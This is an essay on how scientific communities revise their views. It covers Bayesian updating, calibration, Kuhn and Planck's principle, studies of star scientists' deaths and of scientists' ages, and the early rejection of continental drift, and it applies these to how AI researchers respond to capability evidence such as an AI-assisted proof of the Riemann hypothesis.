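# How scientific communities change their minds, and how quickly AI researchers revise their views on AI capabilities

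## What it means for a research community to update

Scientists have sometimes taken decades to accept a result that contradicted what most of them believed, and at other times a few years. Historians, sociologists and economists of science have long studied why the time varies. The question now also arises in artificial intelligence (AI). When an AI system does something most experts thought was far off, how quickly should they revise their views, and how quickly do they?

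In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He produced it with Claude, the company's AI model, and wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two mathematical organisations, including the developer of Lean, confirmed the proof a day later. A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker statement, a proof that human experts had already worked through.

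Capability evidence is any result that bears on what AI systems can do, including both proofs, scores on standard tests, and trials in real workplaces. Updating means changing how likely one thinks something is after seeing evidence. A mathematician who thought in September that no machine would settle a problem of this rank for thirty years should have updated by December. How much she should have updated depends on what else she believed and which claim she was reconsidering.

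### How far a result should move a belief

Probability theory has a rule for this, Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. As the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* sets it out, one multiplies the odds held before the evidence (the prior odds) to get the odds one should hold afterwards (the posterior odds):

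posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher gives a 1% chance to the claim that an AI system will run a biology laboratory without human help within ten years. Then a system plans and completes a month-long experiment on its own. She thinks there was a 50% chance of seeing this by now if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is ten. Her odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 imagined worlds, the claim is true in 100, and 50 of those contain the experiment. It is false in the other 9,900, and 495 of those contain the experiment. So the claim is true in 50 of the 545 worlds that contain the experiment.

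The researcher has seen strong evidence, responded to it correctly, and still thinks the claim is probably false. She might look stubborn, but two more independent results of the same strength would take her odds to 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. Slow change is therefore sometimes correct, and a sudden swing later does not show that the earlier caution was a mistake.

The unevenness comes from the percentage scale. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page on an online mathematics reference site, recommends taking the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition, so every result with a ratio of ten adds the same amount. The moves from 1% to 9%, from 9% to 50% and from 50% to 91% are equal steps in evidence. The starting point matters just as much as the evidence. A colleague who had given the same claim 20% would go to 71% after the first experiment, and could agree entirely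 about the evidence with someone who started at 1% while still being some sixty points apart.

Real disputes tend to be about two inputs that the example assumed. One is independence, which requires that, whether we assume the claim is true or false, learning one result does not change the probability of the others. Three records set by the same model in the same week are not independent in this sense. If the second was nearly certain given the first, its likelihood ratio is close to one and it should barely change anyone's view. The November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis was probably less informative to someone who had already taken the October proof into account.

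How much people update also depends on which claim they are judging. A computer-checked proof settles whether AI can help prove a famous conjecture. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI can help mathematicians understand one, because this proof runs to some 60,000 pages and, Landymore reports, Alpöge published no plain-language explanation with it. Two people who disagree about how impressive the result is may just be judging it against different claims.

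People do not follow the rule closely even when nobody disputes the inputs. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, ran an experiment whose simplest version gave 500 participants even odds on a yes-or-no question and then one signal of known reliability, at sixteen different strengths. Participants moved too far on weak signals, treating the very weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and not far enough on strong ones. The crossover came at a signal that is right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. In their fitted curve, perceived strength equals 0.88 times true strength raised to the power 0.76, where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On that curve a ratio of ten has the effect of a ratio of roughly five. Applied to the laboratory example, it gives this:

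| Results seen | Correct odds | Correct probability | Probability if each ratio of 10 counts as about 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% | 22% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% | 59% |

The last column extrapolates from an abstract task with small rewards to experts judging their own field. Augenblick and colleagues had the same concern about generalizing from the task, and they found the same pattern of over- and underreaction in betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in the prices of stock-index options. If AI researchers behave likewise, they will overreact to each week's demonstrations and underreact to the rare landmark result.

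### When the probabilities were good to begin with

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a probability, but not whether the starting probability was sensible. To check that, researchers who study judgement use calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of all the occasions on which someone says 80%. If 80% of those statements turn out true, the person is calibrated; if 70% do, overconfident; if 95% do, underconfident. A single miss can't settle whether a forecaster is calibrated. Someone who in 2022 gave a 5% chance to an AI result that arrived in 2026 may have been perfectly calibrated, because one in twenty events given that probability should happen.

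Calibration alone is also a low bar. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be calibrated for life. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a way, due to Allan Murphy, to split a forecaster's average squared error (the Brier score, where lower is better) so that this shows up. For yes-or-no events:

score = c(1 − c) + (1/N) Σ nₜ(rₜ − cₜ)² − (1/N) Σ nₜ(cₜ − c)²

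Group t contains the nₜ forecasts, out of N, that gave probability rₜ. A share cₜ of them came true, and c is the share of all N forecasts that came true. The first term depends only on the events. The second is the penalty for poor calibration. The third, resolution, rewards a forecaster for separating the events that will happen from those that will not, and the man with the 30% forecast scores zero on it. An AI researcher who gives every milestone a 5% chance of arriving next year could likewise be calibrated but no help to anyone who wants to know which abilities will come first.

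In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, weather forecasters were well calibrated and most other people were overconfident. Errors were worst when people estimated unknown quantities. When they gave a range they were 98% sure contained the true value, the value fell outside it 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%. This is directly relevant to timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, because the date is also an unknown quantity.

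Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the theorems on why this feedback matters. A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent can always expect to be calibrated if she knows how all the earlier events turned out. Without that feedback, she can expect it only under further conditions. Someone who forecasts an event thirty years away has to wait that long for feedback. A partial solution is to check whether a forecaster's past revisions predict the direction of the next one.

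### Saying, forecasting and working

When people say a field has changed its mind, they may mean that its members have changed what they say they believe, the probabilities and dates they forecast, or what they work on. These changes need not happen together.

Surveys measure stated belief. Many also ask for probabilities or dates, but respondents usually lose nothing by being wrong, and the people who choose to reply may differ from those who don't. Forecasting tournaments measure forecasts. The organisers decide in advance what will count as a yes, then score each entrant when the answer is known. Because the questions must be narrow enough to settle, a tournament can show that people expect a certain test score by a certain date, but not what they think the score would mean. Publication counts measure what people work on. *Science flourishes when leading researchers die, Hippocratic oath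 for scientists*, in Physics World, describes a study of star scientists' deaths that used them.

Researchers' private beliefs, stated beliefs and choice of work can change at different times. A researcher with a laboratory, a grant and four doctoral students in one method may privately conclude that a rival method has won, but carry on for years because switching is difficult. A student with no such ties may join the rival method because the jobs are there, without a firm opinion on its prospects. Judged by publication counts, the older researcher would look unconvinced and the student would look like a believer. Surveys can mislead too, since people may shade their answers towards whatever sounds respectable in their department. A claim that experts were slow to update therefore needs to specify which of the three was slow to change.

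### Paradigms, Planck's remark and who does the changing

Much of the vocabulary for describing change in science comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) defined paradigms as "universally recognized scientific achievements that for a time provide model problems and solutions". Kuhn also used the word more loosely, for the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides daily work, which he later renamed the "disciplinary matrix" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Today the word usually has a meaning between these two, the theories, methods and model problems that a research community takes for granted.

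Kuhn's account of electricity shows what a paradigm does for a field. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. Benjamin Franklin's theory prevailed largely because it explained the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Electricians could then stop arguing about foundations, and they had guidance on which experiments were worth doing. Most members of the older schools converted or faded away. Jean-Antoine Nollet, the leading electrician on the Continent, held out, and by Franklin's account "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil.

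Argument did not persuade Nollet. Kuhn's general explanation is that supporters of rival paradigms disagree about which problems a theory has to solve and use the same words in different senses, so neither side can prove its case in terms the other accepts. He called the switch between paradigms "a conversion experience that cannot be forced". He was also wary of describing it with probabilities, because working out how probable a theory is would require comparing it with every theory that might fit the data, and scientists have only the few that exist.

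This objection is weaker against the odds form of Bayes' rule, which needs only two rivals and the evidence, and Kuhn himself thought it sensible to ask which of two actual theories fits the facts better. His own best example of quick conversion is nearly a textbook case of a likelihood ratio. Siméon Poisson, an opponent of the wave theory of light, showed that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Augustin Fresnel then demonstrated the spot, and French resistance collapsed. The objection is stronger for claims whose terms are in dispute. Two people can agree on the odds that an AI system will pass a given examination but have no common way to assign odds to its "understanding" the subject.

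Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions is easy to overuse here. Philosophers dispute whether any revolution in his strict sense has ever happened, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* notes. A researcher can also halve her estimate of the time until advanced AI without giving up any of her methods or model problems.

People now use "Planck's principle" to mean that new ideas win because their opponents die, not because anyone persuades them. The idea comes from the physicist Max Planck. Planck (1949), in *A Scientific Autobiography*, recalls his quarrel in the 1890s with Wilhelm Ostwald and others, who held that heat passing from a hot body to a cold one is just like a weight sinking. Planck argued that the flow of heat is different because nothing can completely reverse it. He was right, but he could not get a hearing. His view eventually prevailed through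 Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory, which owed nothing to Planck's arguments. Planck concluded from this that a new idea wins because the people who oppose it die and younger scientists grow up used to it, not because anyone makes the opponents "see the light".

Planck's wording was milder than that. The German text, which Today in Science History prints, uses the verb *pflegt* to say that new truths do not *usually* win by persuasion, but the English translation omits this hedge. O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, traces the line about science advancing funeral by funeral to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it in 1975 and wrongly credited it to Planck. Planck's own career also fits the principle badly. He admits that he had been indifferent to the atomic theory and "to a certain extent even hostile" to it, but in 1900, at 42, he took up Boltzmann's approach to explain his new formula for heat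 radiation. Two experimenters who thought their measurements contradicted that formula soon withdrew the objection after finding an error in their calculations.

A research community can change through conversion, in which existing members change their views, or through entry, in which new people start working in the field. The totals can hide which one occurred. Suppose that 10 of a field's 100 members accept an idea, and that ten years later 80 of its 200 members do. If those 80 are 40 original members and 40 newcomers, then 30 of the original members converted. If they are 10 original members and 70 newcomers, the original members have not changed their views. Surveys of the whole field would show the same rise from 10% to 40% in either case, and only a survey that followed the same people over time could distinguish them. Kuhn adds that the profession may stop counting the holdouts as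 members, which raises the share of believers even though nobody has died or changed their mind.

The distinction matters for AI because replacing a generation of researchers takes decades, while the two Riemann results came about a month apart. A growing field can change faster than that, since newcomers can outnumber veterans who are still working, but even a doctoral student needs several years to train. If experts' views are to keep pace with evidence that arrives monthly, most of the shift has to come from existing researchers changing their minds.

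Scholars of science hold three views on how much to expect scientists to change their minds. The first is that fields change mainly when their leaders leave, because eminent people shape what others can work on. The second is that good evidence persuades scientists of any age, and stubborn old professors are not typical. The third is that resistance is useful, because most claims that would overturn a field are wrong, and a community that accepted them all would lose more than it gained.

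## The view that fields change when their leaders leave

Planck based his conclusion on a single dispute. A proper test would compare fields that lost their leaders with similar fields that didn't, where the losses were unrelated to how the research was going. Retirements don't meet this condition, because people may retire when their line of work is declining. Deaths in mid-career come closer, and *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses them to provide the best evidence that fields change when their leaders leave.

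### What happens to a subfield when its star dies

The study covered 12,935 eminent academic life scientists, roughly 5% of the relevant workforce. Scientists counted as eminent because of their grants, citations, patents, membership of the US National Academy of Sciences or of Medicine, or an award for promising younger researchers. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants, at an average age of 61. About half died after a long illness, and 41% died suddenly.

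Azoulay and colleagues defined each star's subfields by similarity of topic, because the star's own influence would have shaped any borders based on citations or collaborations. They built one subfield around each paper on which the star was last author in the five years before death. (In the life sciences, the last author is normally the head of the laboratory.) To find the articles most similar to each paper, they used a function in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, that compares the words in titles and abstracts and the keywords that professional indexers assign. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died in 2003, had twelve such last-author papers. For one of them, on how budding yeast forms spores, the function returned 72 related articles.

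These subfields are very small. The 452 stars account for 3,076 of them, and half of the pairs of subfields that belong to the same star share no articles.

For each seed paper, the economists then looked for control papers from the same journal and year whose last author was an eminent scientist who was still alive. They kept those that had similar numbers of authors and citations and whose star was within five years of the dead star's age. One of the yeast paper's ten controls was about how the hepatitis C virus multiplies in the body, and came from the laboratory of a biophysicist who had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. The economists treated each control subfield as if its star had died on the same date as the matching star. The 31,142 control subfields had about 77 articles each at that date, compared with 76 in the subfields that lost their star.

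The last step was a before-and-after comparison against those controls, which economists call difference-in-differences. Slightly simplified, the model is:

expected papers in subfield i in year t = exp(β₁ Afterₜ + β₂ Afterₜ × Diedᵢ + effects of the subfield's age, the calendar year and the subfield itself)

"After" switches from 0 to 1 in the year following the real or imaginary death, and "Died" is 1 only where the star really died. β₁ captures the change that subfields of this kind undergo at this stage even without a death, and β₂ captures the additional change attributed to the death. A coefficient b corresponds to a change of 100 × (eᵇ − 1) percent. The economists excluded the star's own papers from the counts so that the loss of the star's output could not by itself cause a fall.

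The "surge" of outsiders is relative to what would otherwise have happened. If the control subfields go from 10 papers a year to 8, and the subfields that lost a star go from 10 to 8.7, the estimated effect is a rise of about 9%, although both groups shrank. The real data showed a similar pattern. Activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but less steeply where the star had died.

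Anyone who had ever written a paper with the star counted as a collaborator. After the death, collaborators' papers in the subfield fell by 20.7% and everyone else's rose by 8.6%. Neither change was visible before the death, and both grew in the years after it. Total output still rose by 5.2%, since collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, fell by 23% for collaborators and rose by 12% for others.

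The extra papers were unusually good ones, at least as later citations measure quality. Azoulay and colleagues ranked every paper by outsiders to the star's circle against all the biomedical papers of the same year:

| Rank of the paper by later citations | Coefficient | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −0.028 | −3% |
| Second quarter | 0.008 | +1% |
| Third quarter | 0.031 | +3% |
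| 75th to 95th percentile | 0.125 | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 0.232 | +26% |
| Above the 99th percentile | 0.320 | +38% |

Only the estimates in the last three rows differ clearly from zero. More outsiders wrote papers after the star's death, and nearly all of the increase was in work that other scientists later used heavily.

The newcomers took up the subfield's central questions, since the growth was strongest in papers close in topic to the star's own. But they drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from inside the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited at least some of it did not rise. The newcomers' references were also more recent. Most of the growth came from authors who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. Few of them were beginners, so the change came largely from working scientists who moved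 in from elsewhere, not from the new generation Planck had expected to take over.

### Why outsiders stay away

Stars can't have kept rivals out mainly by controlling money and journals, because few of them held positions that gave them that control. Azoulay and colleagues found that in the five years before death, only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel and only three had edited a journal.

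They favour a different explanation, that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a living leader. Entering a subfield takes months of learning, and the presence of an eminent figure lowers the chance that anyone will notice or accept a newcomer's work. If this is right, non-collaborators' papers should have increased most after the deaths of the most eminent stars, and they did. These papers rose by 18% where the star's career grants were above the sample median and by 1% where the grants were below it. When the stars are split by citations instead, the rises are 13% for the more cited and 4% for the less cited.

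The idea that outsiders were deterred is inferred from a pattern, since nobody asked them why they had stayed away. Being deterred could also be sensible and have little to do with closed minds. If a star is likely to solve the best problems first, a newcomer is better off working on something else. The check on gatekeeping was also incomplete, because a star can influence a field as an anonymous referee without sitting on any panel or board.

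A well-known scandal shows how directly a leader can control a field. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, describe Piero Anversa, who led research on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells in the early 2000s. He sat on editorial boards and a national funder's advisory board, and he refereed hundreds of papers for *Circulation Research*, more than anyone else in that period. Other laboratories could not reproduce his results. Journals eventually retracted more than 30 related papers, and Anversa had to leave Harvard. The case fits poorly with the view that fields change when their leaders leave, because the contrary evidence came first and led to his departure.

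Kang and colleagues also looked for a general pattern in 28,504 biomedical subfields from the star-death data. They defined a collapse as a two-year drop in citations in the bottom 0.5% of all such changes, and 4,480 subfields had one. Collapses were more likely where a star had written a large share of the papers, where the star's collaborators held more of the NIH money, and where citations came mostly from socially close groups. Subfields whose citations were one standard deviation less socially spread out than average had 74% higher odds of collapse than those one standard deviation more spread out. These are correlations, but they suggest that a dominant leader can leave a field too credulous as well as too skeptical.

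Non-collaborators do not always publish more in a subfield after its star scientist dies. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the more eminent half of the stars in their study and split those stars' subfields at the median of several features. The table gives the change in non-collaborators' papers after the star's death.

| Feature | Where it is weak | Where it is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Articles cluster tightly around one topic | +22% | +7% |
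| Papers cite mostly one another | +17% | +10% |
| Authors write mostly with one another | +14% | +7% |
| Collaborators write many journal editorials (a stand-in for editing journals) | +16% | +9% |
| Collaborators sit on NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Collaborators hold much of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

All six rows point the same way, which is more persuasive than any one of them. The differences in the first three are not statistically significant, and the economists treat all six as correlations, because death is not random with respect to how a subfield is organised. The most striking result is that there was no measurable influx of outsiders where the star's former co-authors helped to decide who got grants. Stars seem to have kept outsiders away by their presence, while their former co-authors may have done so through their influence over funding.

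It is harder to say whether the influx is good for science. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. In the abstract of an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". They dropped that judgement from the published article, where they call the implications for social welfare ambiguous and decline to recommend any policy.

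### Age and the take-up of new ideas

Few leaders die in mid-career, so this view can't explain much unless it is broadened. The usual broader version is that scientists become attached to the ideas they learned in training, which would make fields with more older scientists less open to new ideas.

Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, tested this on 20 million biomedical articles. According to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas*, they searched titles and abstracts for the most common phrases of one to three words and found the year each first appeared, so they could see which papers used new terms. Scientists were most likely to use new terms in the first 10 to 15 years after their first publication, though BioEd Online reported that the very newest scientists were an exception. The method measures willingness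 to use new ideas, whoever thought of them, rather than creativity.

The age mix within a team mattered too. The papers most likely to try new ideas had a young first author, who usually does most of the work, and a more experienced last author. Removing senior scientists would break up these teams. Older scientists may also help new ideas spread. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, a working paper on the same kind of biomedical data, finds that researchers close to an innovator in the network adopt the ideas of young innovators most, while more distant researchers adopt those of mid-career innovators most.

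In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (2022), Cui, Wu and Evans followed about 1.1 million researchers who had published at least ten papers over twenty years or more. In every field they examined, the average age of the work these researchers cited rose as their careers went on. Overall it rose by about one month per career year, from eight years at the start to twelve after forty years. Fields with a larger share of scientists twenty or more years into their careers also had lower turnover of research topics from one year to the next. Past ageing predicted later turnover better than turnover predicted ageing, which is some evidence that ageing slows turnover rather than the reverse, though they write that they "cannot identify causal mechanisms".

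Scientists who cite old work are not necessarily closed to new ideas. Mathematicians cite the oldest work of any field, about thirteen years old on average, compared with about seven for computer scientists. The average age of mathematicians' references also rises fastest. Cui and colleagues argue that old work keeps its value in mathematics because methods of proof change little.

Their most provocative claim is that older scientists actively fight new ideas. An automatic classifier sorted 236 million citations by purpose, and the share of papers containing at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over a thirty-year career, with the criticism falling disproportionately on younger authors. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the "critical" category included every citation that the classifier labelled "contrast or compare". Those could include comparisons of a paper's results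 with those of an earlier method, which are routine in experimental work.

A later version of the research, with Yiling Lin as an additional author, appeared in *Science* in May 2026. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) summarises it for the University of Chicago. Across 12.5 million scientists, older researchers were better at connecting previously unconnected ideas, while younger ones produced more "disruptive" work, which replaces old ideas. Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

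Much depends here on how one measures disruption. The usual index for a paper is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high score is supposed to mean that people have stopped needing the earlier work. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that it records citing habits and nothing more. A paper that only three later papers bear on can score 0.33 if two of them cite it alone and the third cites it with its references, and nobody would call that a breakthrough. When they added the missing country names to a chart in the *Science* article, the most disruptive countries turned out to be Iraq and Nigeria, where more than 55% of papers had positive scores, against 34% in India and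 27% in China.

Larrègue and Gingras also dispute the *Science* article's claim about retirement, which matters more here because it is the closest thing to a test of ordinary departures. After 1994, American universities could no longer force professors to retire, and the article argued that US researchers then began to cite older work than their British colleagues did. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the gap was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. In a different database, they found practically no gap between 1995 and 2024, with an average reference age of 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain. References had been getting older in both countries since long before 1994. On this evidence, the end of compulsory retirement did not noticeably slow American science, and the case for the view again rests on the 452 deaths.

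The month-per-year ageing of references does not depend on the disputed index, so the criticism does not affect it. It is an average, though, and careers vary a good deal. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, which shares two authors with the *Science* article, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly scientists add new fields as they publish. Among 87,419 people with careers of at least forty years, the quarter who kept moving into new fields were about as disruptive late in their careers, as measured by the disputed index, as the most specialised quarter were at the start. They also found, without using the index, that the work a scientist cites most often tends to date from early in their career, and that this was less true of those who kept moving. Moving between fields may keep scientists open to new ideas, or scientists who are already open may be more likely to move.

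### From papers to beliefs

Even if the star-death result is exactly right, it is about what people work on, which can change while their opinions stay the same. A collaborator who stopped publishing in the subfield may have lost a partner, a laboratory or a grant. The study is strong evidence that researchers enter a subfield after a star dies, but it provides almost no evidence either way about whether researchers change their minds.

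The study by Azoulay and colleagues also concerns ordinary research. They chose biomedicine partly because it has had one settled framework for decades. They doubt that individuals can delay a real revolution for long, since scientists would lose too much by ignoring a far-reaching new truth. They note that researchers who tested whether established scientists accept such theories more slowly than novices have found little support for the claim. The newcomers in their own data did not make a radical break with earlier work, at least as measured by an early version of the disruption index. They describe "small r" revolutions, in which new ideas emerge without necessarily eclipsing the old ones.

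The ages at which the stars died raise a more basic problem for Planck's version. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the estimated effect for those who died at an advanced age was small and imprecise. If fields changed because stubborn old professors died, the effect should be larger for the older stars. The result makes more sense if leaders deter outsiders when they are at the height of their careers, and if a subfield has usually begun to open by the time its leader is old. In that case, the departures that every field experiences, at the end of long careers, may change very little.

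The study also doesn't show how much of all scientific change happens this way. The 452 eminent scientists who died were 3.5% of those in the sample, over 29 years. A death raised outsiders' contributions by 8.6%, but outsiders already produced most of the subfield's output. Leaders clearly affect who works on what, but this evidence falls far short of showing that fields change mainly when leaders leave.

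### What the view predicts for machine learning

If the deterrence account holds in machine learning, researchers with unfamiliar methods should avoid topics that a famous, active researcher dominates. When that researcher dies or stops working on the topic, people from other areas should publish more papers on it, with the largest increase among the most-cited papers. The increase should be smaller where the leader's former students and co-authors control hiring, funding or conference programmes.

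The prediction extends to beliefs about what AI can do only if leaders shape what their colleagues think as well as what they work on. If they do, the field's opinion would shift mostly as newcomers arrive and leaders leave, and established researchers' forecasts would barely change after a landmark result.

Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their findings to fields that are organised differently. Where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, they expect insiders to take over the field, because insiders control access to the equipment. Where people work alone or in very small groups, they expect change to be easier. Machine learning has features of both. Few organisations can afford the computing power to train the largest models, but a small group can test an idea on a model that someone else has released. Much of the work also happens in companies, and Azoulay and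 colleagues say it is an open question whether their results apply to industrial research.

No one appears to have repeated the star-death study for machine learning. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left universities for industry, in work presented in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). They counted 221 such moves in North America between 2004 and 2018, and found that students from the affected universities later founded fewer and less well-funded AI start-ups. Their study is not a substitute for the star-death study because they did not look at who entered the departing professors' research topics. Professors who move to a large technology company also remain in the field, and may have more influence over it than before.

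The nearest comparison to the star-death study is *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025). It followed more than 5,000 researchers who were already publishing at the top machine learning conferences before 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won over much of the field. Previously successful researchers and members of established teams were slower to change topic. They kept publishing, but after 2012 staying on old topics was associated with fewer citations. Bao and colleagues contrast this with biomedicine, where the opening for outsiders came when a leader died. In machine learning, a comparable opening appeared while the leaders were still working, because the expertise behind their advantage had lost much of its value.

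## The view that good evidence converts scientists of any age

The neural network AlexNet won over much of machine learning while the field's leaders were still alive and publishing. People who think good evidence persuades scientists of any age consider this typical. They accept that stubborn old opponents exist, but think there are too few to hold up a field once the results are strong enough. Their evidence comes from studies of the ages at which scientists accepted or rejected new theories, and from the history of continental drift, which geologists rejected in the 1920s and quickly accepted in the late 1960s.

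### How much age explains

Planck's dispute is a poor example of the rule he drew from it. Peter Messeri (1988), in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, points out that Ostwald, the opponent Planck complained about, was only five years older than him. Boltzmann, whose work settled the dispute in Planck's favour, was fourteen years older than Planck. By Planck's rough account, the dispute took not much more than ten years, too short a time for one generation to replace another.

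Charles Darwin made the same prediction as Planck. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he wrote that he looked to "young and rising naturalists" to judge his theory fairly. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 with a sample of 67 British scientists, and the blog Nintil summarises their results. Ten years after Darwin's book came out, 50 of the 67 had accepted the theory. Their average age was 39.6, compared with 48.1 for those who had not. Yet age explained less than 10% of the variation in who accepted, and among those who did, older scientists were no slower than younger ones.

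A gap of 8.5 years sounds too large to explain so little, but the arithmetic allows it. On the simplest linear measure,

share explained = d² × p(1 − p) / s²

where d is the gap between the average ages, p is the share of people who accepted, and s is the standard deviation of age in the whole sample. With d = 8.5 and p = 50/67, the share falls below 10% once s is more than about 12 years. Ages that spread out leave a great deal of overlap, with plenty of young holdouts and plenty of elderly converts.

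Diamond repeated the analysis for cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history, which divided economic historians from the 1960s. For *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980), he classified 117 people as cliometricians or not and compared their years of birth. Younger people were more likely to be cliometricians, and the difference was statistically significant, but age again accounted for less than 10% of the variance. Diamond had also tested the theory of marginal utility in economics, but doubted the value of the result. The people known to have accepted that theory were between 4 and 34 years old when it appeared in 1871, so the sample included nobody old enough to be expected to resist a new theory.

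Nintil cites Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker (1995) for the same pattern in cliometrics and plate tectonics, where age had a small effect or none. Most of these studies have the weakness of looking only at theories that turned out to be right. If young scientists accept new theories more readily whether they are right or wrong, studying only the successes would make them look perceptive. Diamond tested this in 1988 with polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the 1960s until they traced it to impurities. Young scientists were no more likely to believe in it than older ones.

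The largest study, a chapter on openness to innovation in the *Handbook of Genius*, supports Planck's view. It covers 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s and almost 4,000 scientists. According to Nintil, scientists younger than the average were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea as older ones. Supporters and opponents differed in age by 14.6 years, and the most committed people on each side by almost twice that. But the effect of age varied widely between controversies. For Freud's psychoanalysis, the correlation between age and acceptance was −0.50, which means age explained a quarter of the variation. For the campaign against spontaneous generation (the belief that living things can arise from non-living matter), it was +0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

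Liberal social attitudes also predicted support in that study. Perhaps age matters less in technical disputes than when a theory also bears on religion or morals, but there are too few controversies to settle this. The studies do rule out the strong form of Planck's principle, since in most of them the majority of older scientists were persuaded.

An average also doesn't show whether a committed opponent ever changes sides. James Jeans did, after years of defending a classical account of heat radiation against Planck's. *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (1991), by Geoffrey Gorham, is about his change of mind. By 1914 Jeans was writing the Physical Society of London's report in favour of quantum theory. Jeans (1924), in *Report on Radiation and the Quantum-Theory*, recalled that most British physicists had then been so suspicious of the theory that the report "had to be an apologia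 as well as an exposition". He was only 36 in 1914, so his case is evidence about commitment more than about age.

### Why geologists rejected continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. As evidence, he pointed out that the coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, as do the sequences of rock on either side of the Atlantic. The two continents also share many fossil plants and animals up to the Cretaceous period and far fewer afterwards. Glaciers left debris in South Africa, Brazil, Argentina, India and Australia at a time when the northern continents were tropical. If the continents had been where they are now, an ice sheet would have covered much of the southern hemisphere.

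His timing should have been good, because geologists needed a new theory of how mountains form. Most nineteenth-century geologists had thought that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, so that its surface wrinkled into mountains like the skin of a drying apple. Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift* that this theory had serious problems by the early twentieth century. The folded rocks of the Alps and the Appalachians implied far too much shrinkage, and physicists had found that radioactivity keeps the Earth's interior hot.

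Most geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift. He thought that the continents ploughed through the ocean floor, driven by tides and by a weak force that pushes land away from the poles. Critics replied that both forces were much too small. Rollin Chamberlin, an American geologist, complained at a symposium in 1928 that to believe Wegener "we must forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years". Opponents explained the fossils shared between continents by land bridges that had since sunk. In 1943 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson wrote that nearly everyone qualified to read the fossils thought they were evidence against drift, and marvelled that people without that training should overrule them. Generalist Academy's *Science wars* (2019) reprints the passage.

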